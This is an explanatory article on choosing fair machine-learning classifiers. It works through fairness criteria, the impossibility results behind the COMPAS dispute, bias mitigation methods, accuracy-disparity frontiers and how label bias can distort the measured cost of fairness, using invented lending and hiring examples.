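# Choosing a Fair Machine-Learning Model: The Accuracy-Disparity Trade-off and the Criteria It Leaves Out

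## Accuracy, disparity and the choice of a model

Banks, employers, welfare agencies and courts use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a benefit or bail. These models are usually classifiers, programs that learn from past cases to sort new ones into two classes, such as applicants who will repay a loan and those who will not. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study how the resulting decisions differ between groups such as men and women, or black and white people. Some of their work bears on how to choose a classifier, since a team that builds one usually ends up with many candidates, some more accurate and some with smaller gaps between groups.

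### Scores, thresholds and utility

Suppose a lender uses a classifier that gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender approves everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. With a higher threshold, fewer borrowers default, but the lender refuses more people who would have repaid. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, counting both approved applicants who repay and refused applicants who would have defaulted.

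Accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, which a lender usually would not. Utility is the broader term for what the decision-maker wants from the model, whether accuracy, profit or people helped. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) considers a lender who makes money only if more than 82% of borrowers repay, so a default costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning away a borrower who would have repaid.

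A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, by which analysts compare groups. Hardt and colleagues point out that deleting the attribute from the data does little good, because other features often predict it.

### Four measures of fairness

Suppose the lender has 200 applicants, half in Group A and half in Group B, and a classifier that gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.3. The lender approves everyone who scores 0.8. The figures are invented, and they include the outcomes that refused applicants would have had, which no real lender knows.

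| | Group A, approved | Group A, refused | Group B, approved | Group B, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 48 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| Would default | 12 | 28 | 4 | 56 |

The lender gets 148 of the 200 decisions right, an accuracy of 74%. Only 80% of the approved applicants repay, so a lender that breaks even at 82% repayment would still lose money.

The base rate, the share of a group who would repay, is 60% in Group A and 40% in Group B. We write Y = 1 for repayment, D = 1 for approval, S for the score and G for the group.

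Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The lender approves 60 of 100 people in Group A and 20 of 100 in Group B, a gap of 40 percentage points.

Equal opportunity looks only at people who merit the loan, and requires that they get it equally often. In statistical terms, the true positive rates must match:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

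Here 48 of 60 good applicants in Group A get a loan (80%), against 16 of 40 in Group B (40%).

Equalised odds extends the requirement to people who would default, so that false positive rates must match too:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

In Group A 12 of 40 defaulters get a loan (30%), and in Group B 4 of 60 do (6.7%).

Calibration starts from the score instead. People with the same score should repay equally often whatever their group:

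P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

In both groups, 80% of applicants with a score of 0.8 repay (48 of 60 in Group A and 16 of 20 in Group B), as do 30% of those with a score of 0.3 (12 of 40 and 24 of 80). The classifier is therefore perfectly calibrated, but it fails the other three criteria badly.

A model either meets such a fairness criterion or fails it, which is little help in comparing models that all fail. Analysts therefore measure the disparity, which is the size of the gap between groups. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) defines a "fairness score" of this kind, for example the absolute difference between two groups' approval rates.

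### Why the measures conflict

In general, no classifier can satisfy all four. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers scores that are calibrated in the strict sense that, for example, 80% of people with a score of 0.8 have the positive outcome. The paper proves that the groups can then have the same average score among people with the positive outcome, and the same average among people with the negative outcome, only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

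The lender's figures show why the conditions conflict. Calibrated scores must average out at the base rate, which is 0.6 in Group A and 0.4 in Group B, so the group averages must differ by 0.2. If repayers had the same average score in both groups, and defaulters did too, that difference would be possible only if every repayer scored 1 and every defaulter scored 0. The lender's repayers instead average 0.70 in Group A and 0.50 in Group B. Accepting near-equality does not help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all the conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The result also holds for scores that human judges assign.

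For yes-or-no decisions, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar conflict from an identity that every confusion table obeys:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the base rate, FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of approved applicants who repay. Suppose the lender manages to approve 80% of good applicants in both groups while keeping the PPV at 80%. By the identity, the false positive rate must then be 30% in Group A and 13.3% in Group B, so equalised odds fails. The lender could raise Group B's false positive rate to 30% by approving more defaulters. But then 18 of the 50 people approved in Group B would default, and the PPV there would drop to 64%, compared with 80% in Group A. Demographic parity would fail as well, because the lender would approve 60% of applicants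 in Group A and 50% in Group B.

This arithmetic underlies the field's best-known dispute, which concerned COMPAS, Northpointe's score for estimating a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe replied that black and white defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend. Chouldechova showed that these claims could both be true. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and true positive rates were equal across the two groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

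The theorems do not settle which criterion should give way, and each candidate has known weaknesses. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and because it rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. Chouldechova finds demographic parity reasonable for hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Calibration offers little protection against discrimination, because the most accurate possible score already satisfies it without any fairness constraint.

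Equalised odds and equal opportunity depend on a reliable record of who merited which outcome. They also do not account for why scores differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases that show this. In one, the best score uses race or a proxy for it, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses wealth, which predicts repayment directly and also differs by race. Outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint distribution in both cases, so no test that uses only those quantities can distinguish them.

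The criteria also differ in price. Using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, Hardt and colleagues calculated how much of the maximum profit their lender would keep under each rule:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for all races | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The ordering is more informative than the percentages because the calculation counted default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than default on a given new loan. The team chose that measure partly because it made the differences between criteria easier to see.

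### Dominated models and the frontier

Once the lender has settled on a measure of disparity, some models drop out without any argument about values. A dominated model is one that another model matches on every criterion and beats on at least one. The frontier, or Pareto frontier, is the set of models that no other available model dominates. Take four candidates, again with invented figures:

| Candidate | Accuracy | Gap in approval rates | Gap in true positive rates |
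|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 74% | 40 points | 40 points |
| Model 2 | 73% | 25 points | 20 points |
| Model 3 | 72% | 30 points | 5 points |
| Model 4 | 70% | 10 points | 12 points |

If the lender cares about accuracy and approval rates, Model 2 dominates Model 3, and the frontier consists of Models 1, 2 and 4. If the lender cares about accuracy and true positive rates instead, Model 3 is on the frontier and dominates Model 4. A lender who cares about all three columns cannot rule out any of the models. The frontier therefore depends on which criteria the lender chooses and which models have been trained.

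### Where bias mitigation acts

A bias mitigation method is meant to reduce disparity by changing the data, the training or the outputs. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 publications on such methods and found 123 that change the data, 212 that change the training and 56 that change the outputs, with some overlap.

Reweighing, a simple change to the data, gives each training case a weight so that group and outcome look statistically unrelated. Among the 200 applicants above, 100 would repay, so if group and outcome were unrelated, each group would have 50 repayers. Group A has 60 and Group B has 40, so each repayer in Group A gets a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and each in Group B gets 50/40, or 1.25. A more intrusive method, "massaging", switches the recorded outcomes of some people near the decision boundary.

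Methods that act during training usually either add a penalty for disparity to the error that the algorithm minimises or set a limit on the finished model's disparity. They need access to the training process, and engineers often have to redesign them for each type of model.

Changing the outputs leaves the trained model unchanged. The lender might use a different threshold for each group, or approve borderline applicants from the disadvantaged group and refuse those from the other. Hardt and colleagues favour this approach because it needs only aggregate statistics on scores, outcomes and groups. However, the lender must know each applicant's group when making the decision.

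These differences in technique may matter less than they seem to. Wilms and Heitz show that the best attainable frontier, taken over every possible decision rule, depends on the population, the decision-maker's utility and the measure of fairness, not on where the mitigation acts. In one of their examples, a training method produced separate thresholds for each group without access to the protected attribute. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) adds experimental support. In its tests on a US health survey, the most accurate unconstrained model, once its outputs were adjusted, could match or dominate every other fairness-aware model.

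### The datasets behind the evidence

Much of the evidence on accuracy and disparity comes from a few public datasets. In the survey by Hort and colleagues, 77% of the 324 publications with experiments used Adult, 51% used COMPAS and 30% used German Credit.

- Adult holds 48,842 records from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.
- COMPAS, as a dataset, covers defendants who received the risk score in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and the task is to predict a new arrest within two years.
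- German Credit, which the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* distributes, divides borrowers from the 1970s into good and bad credit risks.
- MEPS, the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, has recorded Americans' use of health care since 1996, according to AHRQ's *Survey Background* (AHRQ is a US health research agency), and the usual task is to predict ten or more medical visits in a year.
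- HMDA, named after the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, contains individual US mortgage applications, which lenders must report partly so that the public can spot discriminatory patterns, as the CFPB's *Mortgage data (HMDA)* explains (the CFPB is the US consumer finance regulator).

The three most popular datasets have serious faults. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, point out that nobody can recover borrowers' sex from German Credit, because one code covers single men as well as women who are married, separated or divorced. Many papers have still used sex as the protected attribute, even after the UCI Machine Learning Repository released a corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019). COMPAS records arrests, not offences, so uneven policing distorts the accuracy and fairness that researchers measure on it.

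The problem with Adult is its income cut-off. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, found that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but the 88th among black people and the 89th among women. They rebuilt the data with exact incomes and varied the cut-off. Enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy significantly more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. The accuracy loss measured on Adult therefore depends partly on a cut-off chosen in the 1990s. Ding and colleagues also published larger replacement datasets from newer census surveys.

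HMDA is much bigger and is still in use. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) counts over 140 million loan records for 2007–2017. Preparation also affects how many records a study uses. That paper used 244,107 records for New York in 2017, while *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) used 446,902 for the same state and year.

### The selection task

A lender with one dataset can vary the learning algorithm, its settings, the mitigation method and how strongly to apply it, and every combination yields another model. Hort and colleagues mention one thesis whose author trained 48,000 models per dataset. The lender can deploy only one. Discarding the dominated models shortens the list but will seldom reduce it to one, so the lender must still decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller disparity, and whether to consider anything else.

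## How the accuracy-disparity frontier is drawn

To decide how much accuracy to give up, the lender first needs to know the highest accuracy available at each level of disparity. There are two standard ways to set up that calculation.

### A cap or a weight

The lender can set a cap, δ, on disparity and look for the most accurate model that respects it:

maximise accuracy(m) subject to disparity(m) ≤ δ

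Here m ranges over the models the lender could use. Alternatively, the lender can put a price, λ (lambda), on disparity and look for the best total:

maximise accuracy(m) − λ × disparity(m)

With λ = 0.2, the lender would give up as much as 0.2 points of accuracy to narrow the gap by one point. A cap is easier to explain to a regulator, but a weight is easier to build into training because it only adds a term to what the algorithm already optimises.

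Suppose a model with a gap of 10 points solves the weighted problem at some λ. It also solves the capped problem with δ = 10, because any more accurate model with a gap of 10 points or less would have done better on the weighted problem. Raising λ and tightening the cap both move the lender along the frontier from the most accurate model towards parity.

The reverse can fail when the lender has only a few models. Suppose a lender has one model with 74% accuracy and a 40-point gap, one with 71% and 25 points, and one with 70% and 10 points. None dominates another. A cap of 25 points selects the 71% model, but no value of λ does, because that model beats the 74% model only when λ is above 0.2 and beats the 70% model only when λ is below about 0.07. In general, no weight selects a model that lies below the straight line between two others. If the gaps of the 74% and 70% models favour the same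 group, the lender could do better than the 71% model by tossing a coin for each applicant to decide which of those two to use, which gives 72% accuracy and a 25-point gap on average.

This difficulty disappears when the lender can use any decision rule and applicants' scores are spread smoothly. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in that case, every classifier on the frontier solves the weighted problem for some λ.

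### A worked example

Suppose the lender knows each applicant's true probability of repaying, p. The figures are again invented, with 100 applicants in each group:

| Repayment probability | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 50 |

Approving an applicant is correct with probability p, and refusing is correct with probability 1 − p. The most accurate rule therefore approves everyone with p above 0.5, which means 80 people in Group A and 20 in Group B, a gap of 60 percentage points in approval rates. The lender can expect 76 correct decisions in Group A and 74 in Group B, an overall accuracy of 75%.

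Changing any one of these decisions lowers the expected number of correct decisions by |2p − 1|, the difference between p and 1 − p. It also moves the gap by one point, since each group has 100 people. The lender should therefore start with the applicants whose p is closest to 0.5. Refusing the 20 people in Group A with p = 0.6 and approving the 30 in Group B with p = 0.4 lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2 per person, or 10 in total. Accuracy falls to 70%, and the gap shrinks to 10 points.

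Each remaining change reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.6. The lender can close the gap by approving 10 of the 50 people in Group B with p = 0.2, which loses another 6 correct decisions and leaves accuracy at 67%.

| Approved in Group A | Approved in Group B | Gap | Accuracy | Accuracy lost per point of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 60 points | 75% | |
| 60 | 50 | 10 points | 70% | 0.1 points |
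| 60 | 60 | 0 points | 67% | 0.3 points |

Removing each of the last points of disparity lowers accuracy three times as much as removing each of the earlier ones. The lender always starts with the changes that lose the least accuracy per point of disparity removed, so each further point lowers accuracy at least as much as the one before, and the frontier is steepest near parity.

The last column also gives the values of λ at which the lender switches rules. Below 0.1 it keeps the most accurate rule, between 0.1 and 0.3 it prefers the 70% rule, and above 0.3 it chooses parity. A cap can also reach the points between these rules. With δ = 25, for example, the lender changes 35 decisions at 0.2 each and ends up with 71.5%.

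Equal opportunity gives a different curve for the same applicants. Under the most accurate rule, 94% of Group A applicants who would repay get a loan, compared with 42% in Group B. The 70% rule brings these rates to 75% and 74%. Refusing about one more Group A applicant with p = 0.8 makes the rates equal and gives an accuracy of 69.7%. Full equal opportunity therefore lowers accuracy by 5.3 points here, while full demographic parity lowers it by 8.

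### Why the best rules are thresholds

At the 70% point, the lender uses a threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 in Group A and between 0.2 and 0.4 in Group B. Suppose a rule instead approves someone with p = 0.4 and refuses someone in the same group with p = 0.6. Swapping the two decisions adds 0.4 expected correct decisions without changing the group's approval rate. So for any given approval rate, the best rule approves the people with the highest p in each group, and the lender only has to choose each group's threshold.

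*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves which rules are best for deciding whom to detain before trial. The decision-maker wants to prevent violent crime, but each detention has a cost, c, measured in crimes prevented. The utility of a rule is the average of d × (p − c), where p is a person's risk of violent crime and d is 1 if the rule detains them and 0 otherwise. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk exceeds c. Under demographic parity, the best rule has a separate risk threshold for each group.

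Equal false positive rates also lead to group thresholds, though at different values. The argument treats the false positive rate as a limit on wrongful detentions. Detaining low-risk people uses up that limit quickly, because most of them would not have offended. Releasing some of them lets the court detain a larger number of high-risk people for the same number of wrongful detentions, which prevents more crime. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that such constraints could substantially reduce public safety.

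Their theorem assumes that risk is spread smoothly, so that no block of people shares exactly the same value. The lender's example breaks this assumption. To reach parity, the lender must approve 10 of 50 applicants who look identical, and it can only choose them at random. The solution is also not unique, because refusing 10 of Group A's applicants with p = 0.8 gives 67% as well.

Equalised odds is more awkward because both the true positive rate and the false positive rate must match across groups. Hardt and colleagues plot a curve for each group, showing its true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. The lender needs a pair of rates that both groups can reach. The best such pair may lie below one group's curve, in which case the lender has to randomise between two thresholds for that group. Equal opportunity does not require randomising if the score is continuous.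 Hardt and colleagues also proved that if the score is Bayes-optimal, meaning it equals the true probability given everything the lender observes, adjusting its thresholds gives the best classifier that meets either criterion.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, showed that when the lender does not observe the group, the best rule is still a threshold on the probability of repayment, but the threshold varies from person to person. The lender trains one model to predict repayment and another to predict group membership, then combines the two. The amount of lost accuracy depends on how closely the two predictions are related. If the features that predict repayment predict little about group membership, the loss is small. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the threshold result to several protected attributes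 at once and shows that a lender can reach the same rule during training by weighting each person's errors suitably.

The drawback of group thresholds is that, at the 70% point, the lender refuses people in Group A who have a 60% chance of repaying and approves people in Group B who have a 40% chance. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a single threshold satisfies one understanding of equality by holding everyone to the same standard. But Wilms and Heitz note that if group thresholds count as discriminatory, it is unclear how to classify a model that learned them without access to the protected attribute.

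### When the best rule prefers riskier applicants

The older theorems cover a few standard criteria and mostly describe the best rule at exact parity. Wilms and Heitz extended them to the whole frontier, and to any disparity measured by how much the average member of each group gains from the decisions. Their measure of gain takes the applicant's side. Let v₁₁ be the value to an applicant of receiving a loan and repaying it, v₁₀ of receiving one and defaulting, v₀₁ of a refusal for someone who would have repaid, and v₀₀ of a refusal for someone who would have defaulted. Approval then changes the applicant's expected position by

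b(p) = p × (v₁₁ − v₀₁) + (1 − p) × (v₁₀ − v₀₀)

Wilms and Heitz prove that every rule on the frontier has a single cut-off in each group, but the rule may approve the people below the cut-off (an upper-bound threshold) instead of those above it. When disparity is measured in average gain across whole groups, an upper-bound threshold can be optimal only if b(p) crosses zero somewhere between p = 0 and p = 1, so that approval helps some applicants and harms others. When disparity is measured in approval rates, every approval counts as a gain of 1, so b(p) never crosses zero and it is always best to approve the people above the cut-off. But if a default hurts a borrower as much as a repaid loan helps, then b(p) = 2p − 1, which crosses zero at p = 0.5.

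In their simulated example, the decision-maker gains 1 from each approval that works out and loses 0.5 from each that does not, so without a fairness constraint it approves everyone whose probability of success is above one third. Group 1 has higher probabilities of success than Group 0, so it gains more on average. While the permitted gap is above 0.18, the best rules use ordinary thresholds. Below 0.18, the decision-maker does best by approving people in Group 1 only if their probability of success is low enough.

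The arithmetic resembles the lender's. Narrowing the gap partly means reducing Group 1's average gain, and the decision-maker looks for the way to do this that loses it the least. At first, it approves people in Group 1 who will probably fail and be harmed. Once it has approved everyone in the group, it has to start refusing people who would benefit. If it refuses someone with p = 0.6, it loses 0.4 and removes only 0.2 of benefit, while if it refuses someone certain to succeed, it loses 1 and removes 1. The decision-maker therefore loses least per unit of benefit removed when it refuses the best candidates.

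Each of these changes leaves members of Group 1 worse off, yet the resulting rule is on the frontier. Wilms and Heitz mention a plausible example, a medical treatment that saves people who have a disease and seriously harms those who do not. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) had already found that upper-bound thresholds can be optimal when the groups must have equal positive predictive values, or equal shares of good applicants among those refused. A lender should therefore check whom a rule approves before accepting it because of its place on the curve.

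The theorem has one important gap. It handles a single fairness score at a time, so it does not cover equalised odds.

### The ideal frontier and the attainable one

The curve in the lender's example is an ideal frontier, which shows the best results that any rule could achieve with the information available. It was easy to calculate because the example supplied the true probabilities. Real lenders have only past records, in which outcomes may be biased or missing. They can directly observe only an attainable frontier, the curve that one type of model or one mitigation method reaches on their data. Apart from sampling error, an attainable frontier can never lie above the ideal one, but it can lie far below it.

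Wilms and Heitz trained a simple model, a logistic regression, on 5,000 records from the Adult dataset without the protected attribute, then tried 100 thresholds per group on 40,222 other records. They compared the result with PF-SMG, a method that searches for the whole frontier during training. Their thresholds produced the better curve throughout. The thresholds used the protected attribute and PF-SMG did not, but this cannot explain the whole gap. At the most accurate end of the curve, the best rule has the same threshold for everyone, so the attribute doesn't help there, and PF-SMG was still less accurate. It had replaced the sharp cut-off with a gradual slope. Part of the loss on the PF-SMG curve therefore came from the method, though someone who saw only that curve would have attributed it to the population.

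In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, He and colleagues define the ideal frontier as the highest accuracy of any classifier, including randomised ones, whose fairness gaps stay within a cap. Accuracy and the common disparities are simple functions of the confusion table, which has eight entries for two groups. The search over infinitely many functions therefore reduces to choosing eight numbers, a small problem of a kind that computers solve easily. However, the lender cannot choose these numbers freely. Without further limits, the best table under equalised odds would be that of a perfect classifier, so the difficult part is working out which tables the data allow.

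### Tracing the curve with real models

The most direct approach is to sweep λ:

1. Choose a range of values for λ, starting at 0.
2. For each value, train a model to minimise its error plus λ times its disparity. Training usually needs smooth substitutes for both, because counts of errors jump as the model changes.
3. Measure accuracy and disparity on data that the training did not use.
4. Discard the dominated models and plot the rest.

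Every point on this curve is a model that the lender could deploy, but each requires a training run. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, reduce the work by retraining only the final layer of a neural network. They add an adjustable term for each group to that layer, and these terms behave much like group thresholds.

Post-processing needs only one trained model. The lender takes its scores, tries many pairs of thresholds (one per group) on held-out data and keeps the pairs that no other pair dominates. To be safe, the grid should include upper-bound as well as lower-bound thresholds. In their simulated example, Wilms and Heitz used 1,000 thresholds of each kind per group, which makes 4 million pairs.

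Post-processing can lose much more accuracy when it can use only the yes-or-no decisions than when it can use the scores. If the lender in the worked example had only the decisions, it could close the gap only by switching some of them at random. The most accurate way would be to approve 60 of the 80 people it had refused in Group B. Their average probability of repaying is 0.275, so each switch loses 0.45 correct decisions on average, and accuracy drops to 61.5%, compared with the 67% the lender can reach with scores.

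Chai and colleagues prove a general version of this for equalised odds. If each group's curve of true against false positive rates is concave (it bends downwards throughout), then combining threshold changes with random switching is strictly better than random switching alone. This undermines the frontier drawn by an earlier method, FACT, which relied on random switching. In tests on three datasets, several mitigation methods reached points beyond that frontier.

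### Estimating the limit for one type of model

Chai and colleagues also estimate the best curve that any mitigation method could reach with a given network design. They first train the network several times without a fairness constraint, both on everyone and on each group separately. They use the best accuracies from these runs as ceilings, assuming that no fair version of the network will be more accurate overall or within either group. The two groups' true positive and true negative rates are then treated as four unknowns. For each cap on disparity, a standard optimisation finds the rates that give the highest accuracy without exceeding the cap or the ceilings, and joining these results gives the curve.

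On Adult, COMPAS and the celebrity photographs in CelebA, this curve was nearly flat for equalised odds but fell noticeably as the cap on the demographic parity gap tightened. Chai and colleagues conclude that enforcing equalised odds need not reduce accuracy.

The flat curve is weak evidence for that, because the ceilings can be very loose. In the lender's example, the most accurate rule gets 76% of decisions right in Group A and 74% in Group B. A true positive rate of 78.8% and a true negative rate of 71.1% in both groups would satisfy equalised odds and give exactly those accuracies, so this method would show that equalised odds does not reduce accuracy. But no rule that uses the applicants' probabilities can achieve those rates, and the most accurate rule with equalised odds is right only 69.2% of the time. The method would also show a flat 75% for demographic parity, when the true figure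 at parity is 67%.

A falling curve is more informative, because if even a generous limit drops as the cap tightens, real models must lose at least that much accuracy. For equalised odds, the paper's better evidence comes from the retrained networks, which are actual models and came closer to the limit than the other methods tested.

### Estimating the ideal frontier from probabilities

If the best rules are thresholds on probabilities, the ideal frontier depends only on how those probabilities are distributed in each group. Wilms and Heitz point out that someone could therefore locate the frontier without being able to predict individual outcomes well. An outside auditor, for example, might estimate each group's distribution and check how far a bank's model falls short of the frontier. The bank would still need good individual predictions to reach the frontier.

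Sharma and colleagues turn this idea into an estimator. It needs only each person's group and a soft label, which is the probability that the person has the positive outcome. The features can stay private. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the soft labels at random into two parts.
2. Use one part to estimate the groups' shares of the population, and from these calculate each group's threshold for a given λ.
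3. Apply the thresholds to the other part and calculate the expected error and disparity.
4. Repeat for other values of λ, halving the search range each time until the disparity is as close as desired to its target.

For demographic parity, the thresholds are 1/2 + λ/(2 × share) in the group with the higher approval rate and 1/2 − λ/(2 × share) in the other, where share is the group's share of all applicants. Each of the lender's two groups makes up half of the applicants, so the thresholds are 0.5 + λ and 0.5 − λ. They reach 0.6 and 0.4 when λ = 0.1, and 0.8 and 0.2 when λ = 0.3, the same values of λ at which the lender's choice changed earlier. For equal opportunity, the thresholds are 1/(2 − λ/q) and 1/(2 + λ/q), where q is the share of all applicants who are in the group and would repay. With λ = 0.24, they are 0.80 and 0.31, which matches the equal-opportunity rule in the worked example.

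Sharma and colleagues also show that, for demographic parity, raising λ from 0 to the larger group's share (0.5 for the lender) covers the whole frontier.

Sharma and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated data with known probabilities, on images that many people had labelled, and on the Adult dataset. Over five runs, its curve varied less than those of the competing methods, and no method that trains or adjusts a classifier beat it. MIFPO, a competing method, usually gave an even more optimistic curve for demographic parity. They attribute this to MIFPO optimising a substitute for the real trade-off.

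The method's main weakness is that soft labels are hard to obtain. For the image data, they came from averaging dozens of human opinions, but nobody observes a borrower's true probability of repaying. On Adult, the soft labels came from a logistic regression, so the "ideal" curve there is only as good as that model. Small groups can also require far more data. In the guarantee for demographic parity, the sample needed to estimate a threshold can grow with the inverse fourth power of the group's share, so at the same λ and precision, a group with 10% of the population could need 625 times as much data as one with 50%. The guarantees also cover only values of λ fixed in advance, whereas the halving search chooses them from the data.

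### What better data could add

An ideal frontier applies only to a given set of features. A lender that learned more about its applicants could move beyond it. In *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024) try to measure how far by defining two limits. The data-space limit is the best curve a model can reach from the available features. The label-space limit is the best curve a hypothetical classifier could reach if it already knew everyone's true outcome and group.

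In the lender's figures, about 64 of 100 people in Group A and 38 of 100 in Group B would repay. A classifier that approved exactly these people would be 100% accurate and have a 26-point gap in approval rates. Closing the gap would require 26 wrong decisions out of 200, reducing accuracy to 87%. At parity, the lender can reach 67% accuracy with its present information. Better information might raise that, but not above 87%. Under equal opportunity, the label-space limit stays at 100%, because a perfect classifier approves everyone who would repay in both groups.

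Dehdashtian and colleagues built a neural network, U-FaTE, to estimate the limits. For each λ between 0 and 1, it learns a summary of the data that tracks the outcome closely and the protected attribute as little as possible, with weight 1 − λ on the first goal and λ on the second. A classifier then predicts the outcome from the summary, and its accuracy and disparity give one point on the data-space curve. For the label-space curve, the network also receives the true outcomes and groups as inputs.

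On celebrity photographs and US census records, the two curves for equal opportunity and equalised odds were about 20 points of accuracy apart where large disparities were allowed and about 40 points apart near parity. Better data could therefore help most on these tasks where the fairness demands are strictest.

Dehdashtian and colleagues then compared over 1,000 existing image models with the limits. Most fell well short, but a few beat the data-space limit when the task was to recognise a person's sex fairly across seven racial groups. Dehdashtian and colleagues suggest that these models had learned from larger and better datasets, which is plausible but hard to confirm because the limit itself may be wrong. They acknowledge that U-FaTE is not guaranteed to find the best solution, so its curve may be too low. U-FaTE also uses all the data and keeps none aside for testing, which could make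 the curve too high.

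## Whether the measured accuracy cost is real

A frontier that falls towards parity does not necessarily show how much accuracy a lender must give up for fairness. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object that researchers in this area assume from the start that accuracy and fairness are opposed. The lender can test that assumption. Its frontier measures accuracy only as agreement with past records, which may be biased and may leave out everyone the lender refused. The frontier also depends on which models the lender tried and what data it had.

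### Biased labels

A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Label bias occurs when a protected attribute influences the label but should not. For example, an employer might train a model on the decisions of managers who undervalued some applicants.

Suppose 100 people apply from each group and half of each group are qualified. The managers recorded all 50 qualified people in Group A as suitable, but only 30 of the 50 in Group B. The employer compares three models:

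| Model | Accepted in Group A | Accepted in Group B | Accuracy against the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 50 | 30 | 100% | 90% |
| Also accepts the 20 people the managers overlooked | 50 | 50 | 90% | 100% |
| Also accepts 20 of Group B's rejected applicants at random | 50 | 50 | 90% | 86% |

Both of the fairer models lose 10 points of accuracy when measured against the records. One of them is actually the best of the three models and the other is the worst, but the records don't show which is which.

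The employer can still work out a break-even point. Accepting an extra person raises true accuracy if that person is more likely than not to be qualified, so a fairer model that accepts 20 extra people has higher true accuracy if more than 10 of them are qualified. To find out, the employer could ask someone to reassess a sample of the rejected applicants without knowing their group.

In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan ran a controlled version of this comparison. Nobody can observe the unbiased labels in a real dataset, so they simulated data in which each person had a true label and a recorded label, and randomly distorted the recorded label according to the person's group. They trained classifiers that differed only in how strongly the training enforced fairness, and scored each one against both sets of labels. On simulated data based on COMPAS, the fairer classifiers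 were less accurate against the recorded labels but more accurate against the true ones.

The result depends on the assumption that true labels are independent of the protected attribute, so that both groups have the same base rate. The result is not circular, because a classifier that decides at random also treats the groups equally but is still inaccurate. Wick and colleagues accept, however, that if the groups really differ, enforcing fairness could reduce accuracy. They leave practitioners to judge whether the assumption fits their case.

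*Unlocking Fairness* (2019) also uses the assumption in a training method. The method adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities, calculated on people who have no labels. Accuracy improved along with fairness, even when the labelled sample was skewed. In a review that NeurIPS published with the paper, a referee objected that the method assumes the unlabelled data are fair and that every experiment used synthetic data. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its ideas, although the reviewers remained dissatisfied with the experiments. The simulations show that label bias can reverse the slope of the curve, but they do not show how often it does.

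A mortgage study gives a real example of a plainly wrong label. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) describes earlier work in which Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou trained a model on the 2019 HMDA records to predict whether a lender had approved each application. A mitigation method cut the gap in approval rates from 17.4 points to 1.5 and raised the number of black applicants the model approved from 4,722 to 12,494. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and by almost 15 points for black applicants. But a "false positive" here is someone a past lender had refused, so the drop measures how far the fairer model departed from past decisions. Nobody knows how many of the extra borrowers would have repaid.

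### Outcomes that nobody observed

Using repayment as the label creates another difficulty, because a lender sees repayment only for people it approved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A model can look accurate on past borrowers and be badly wrong about applicants the lender rejected.

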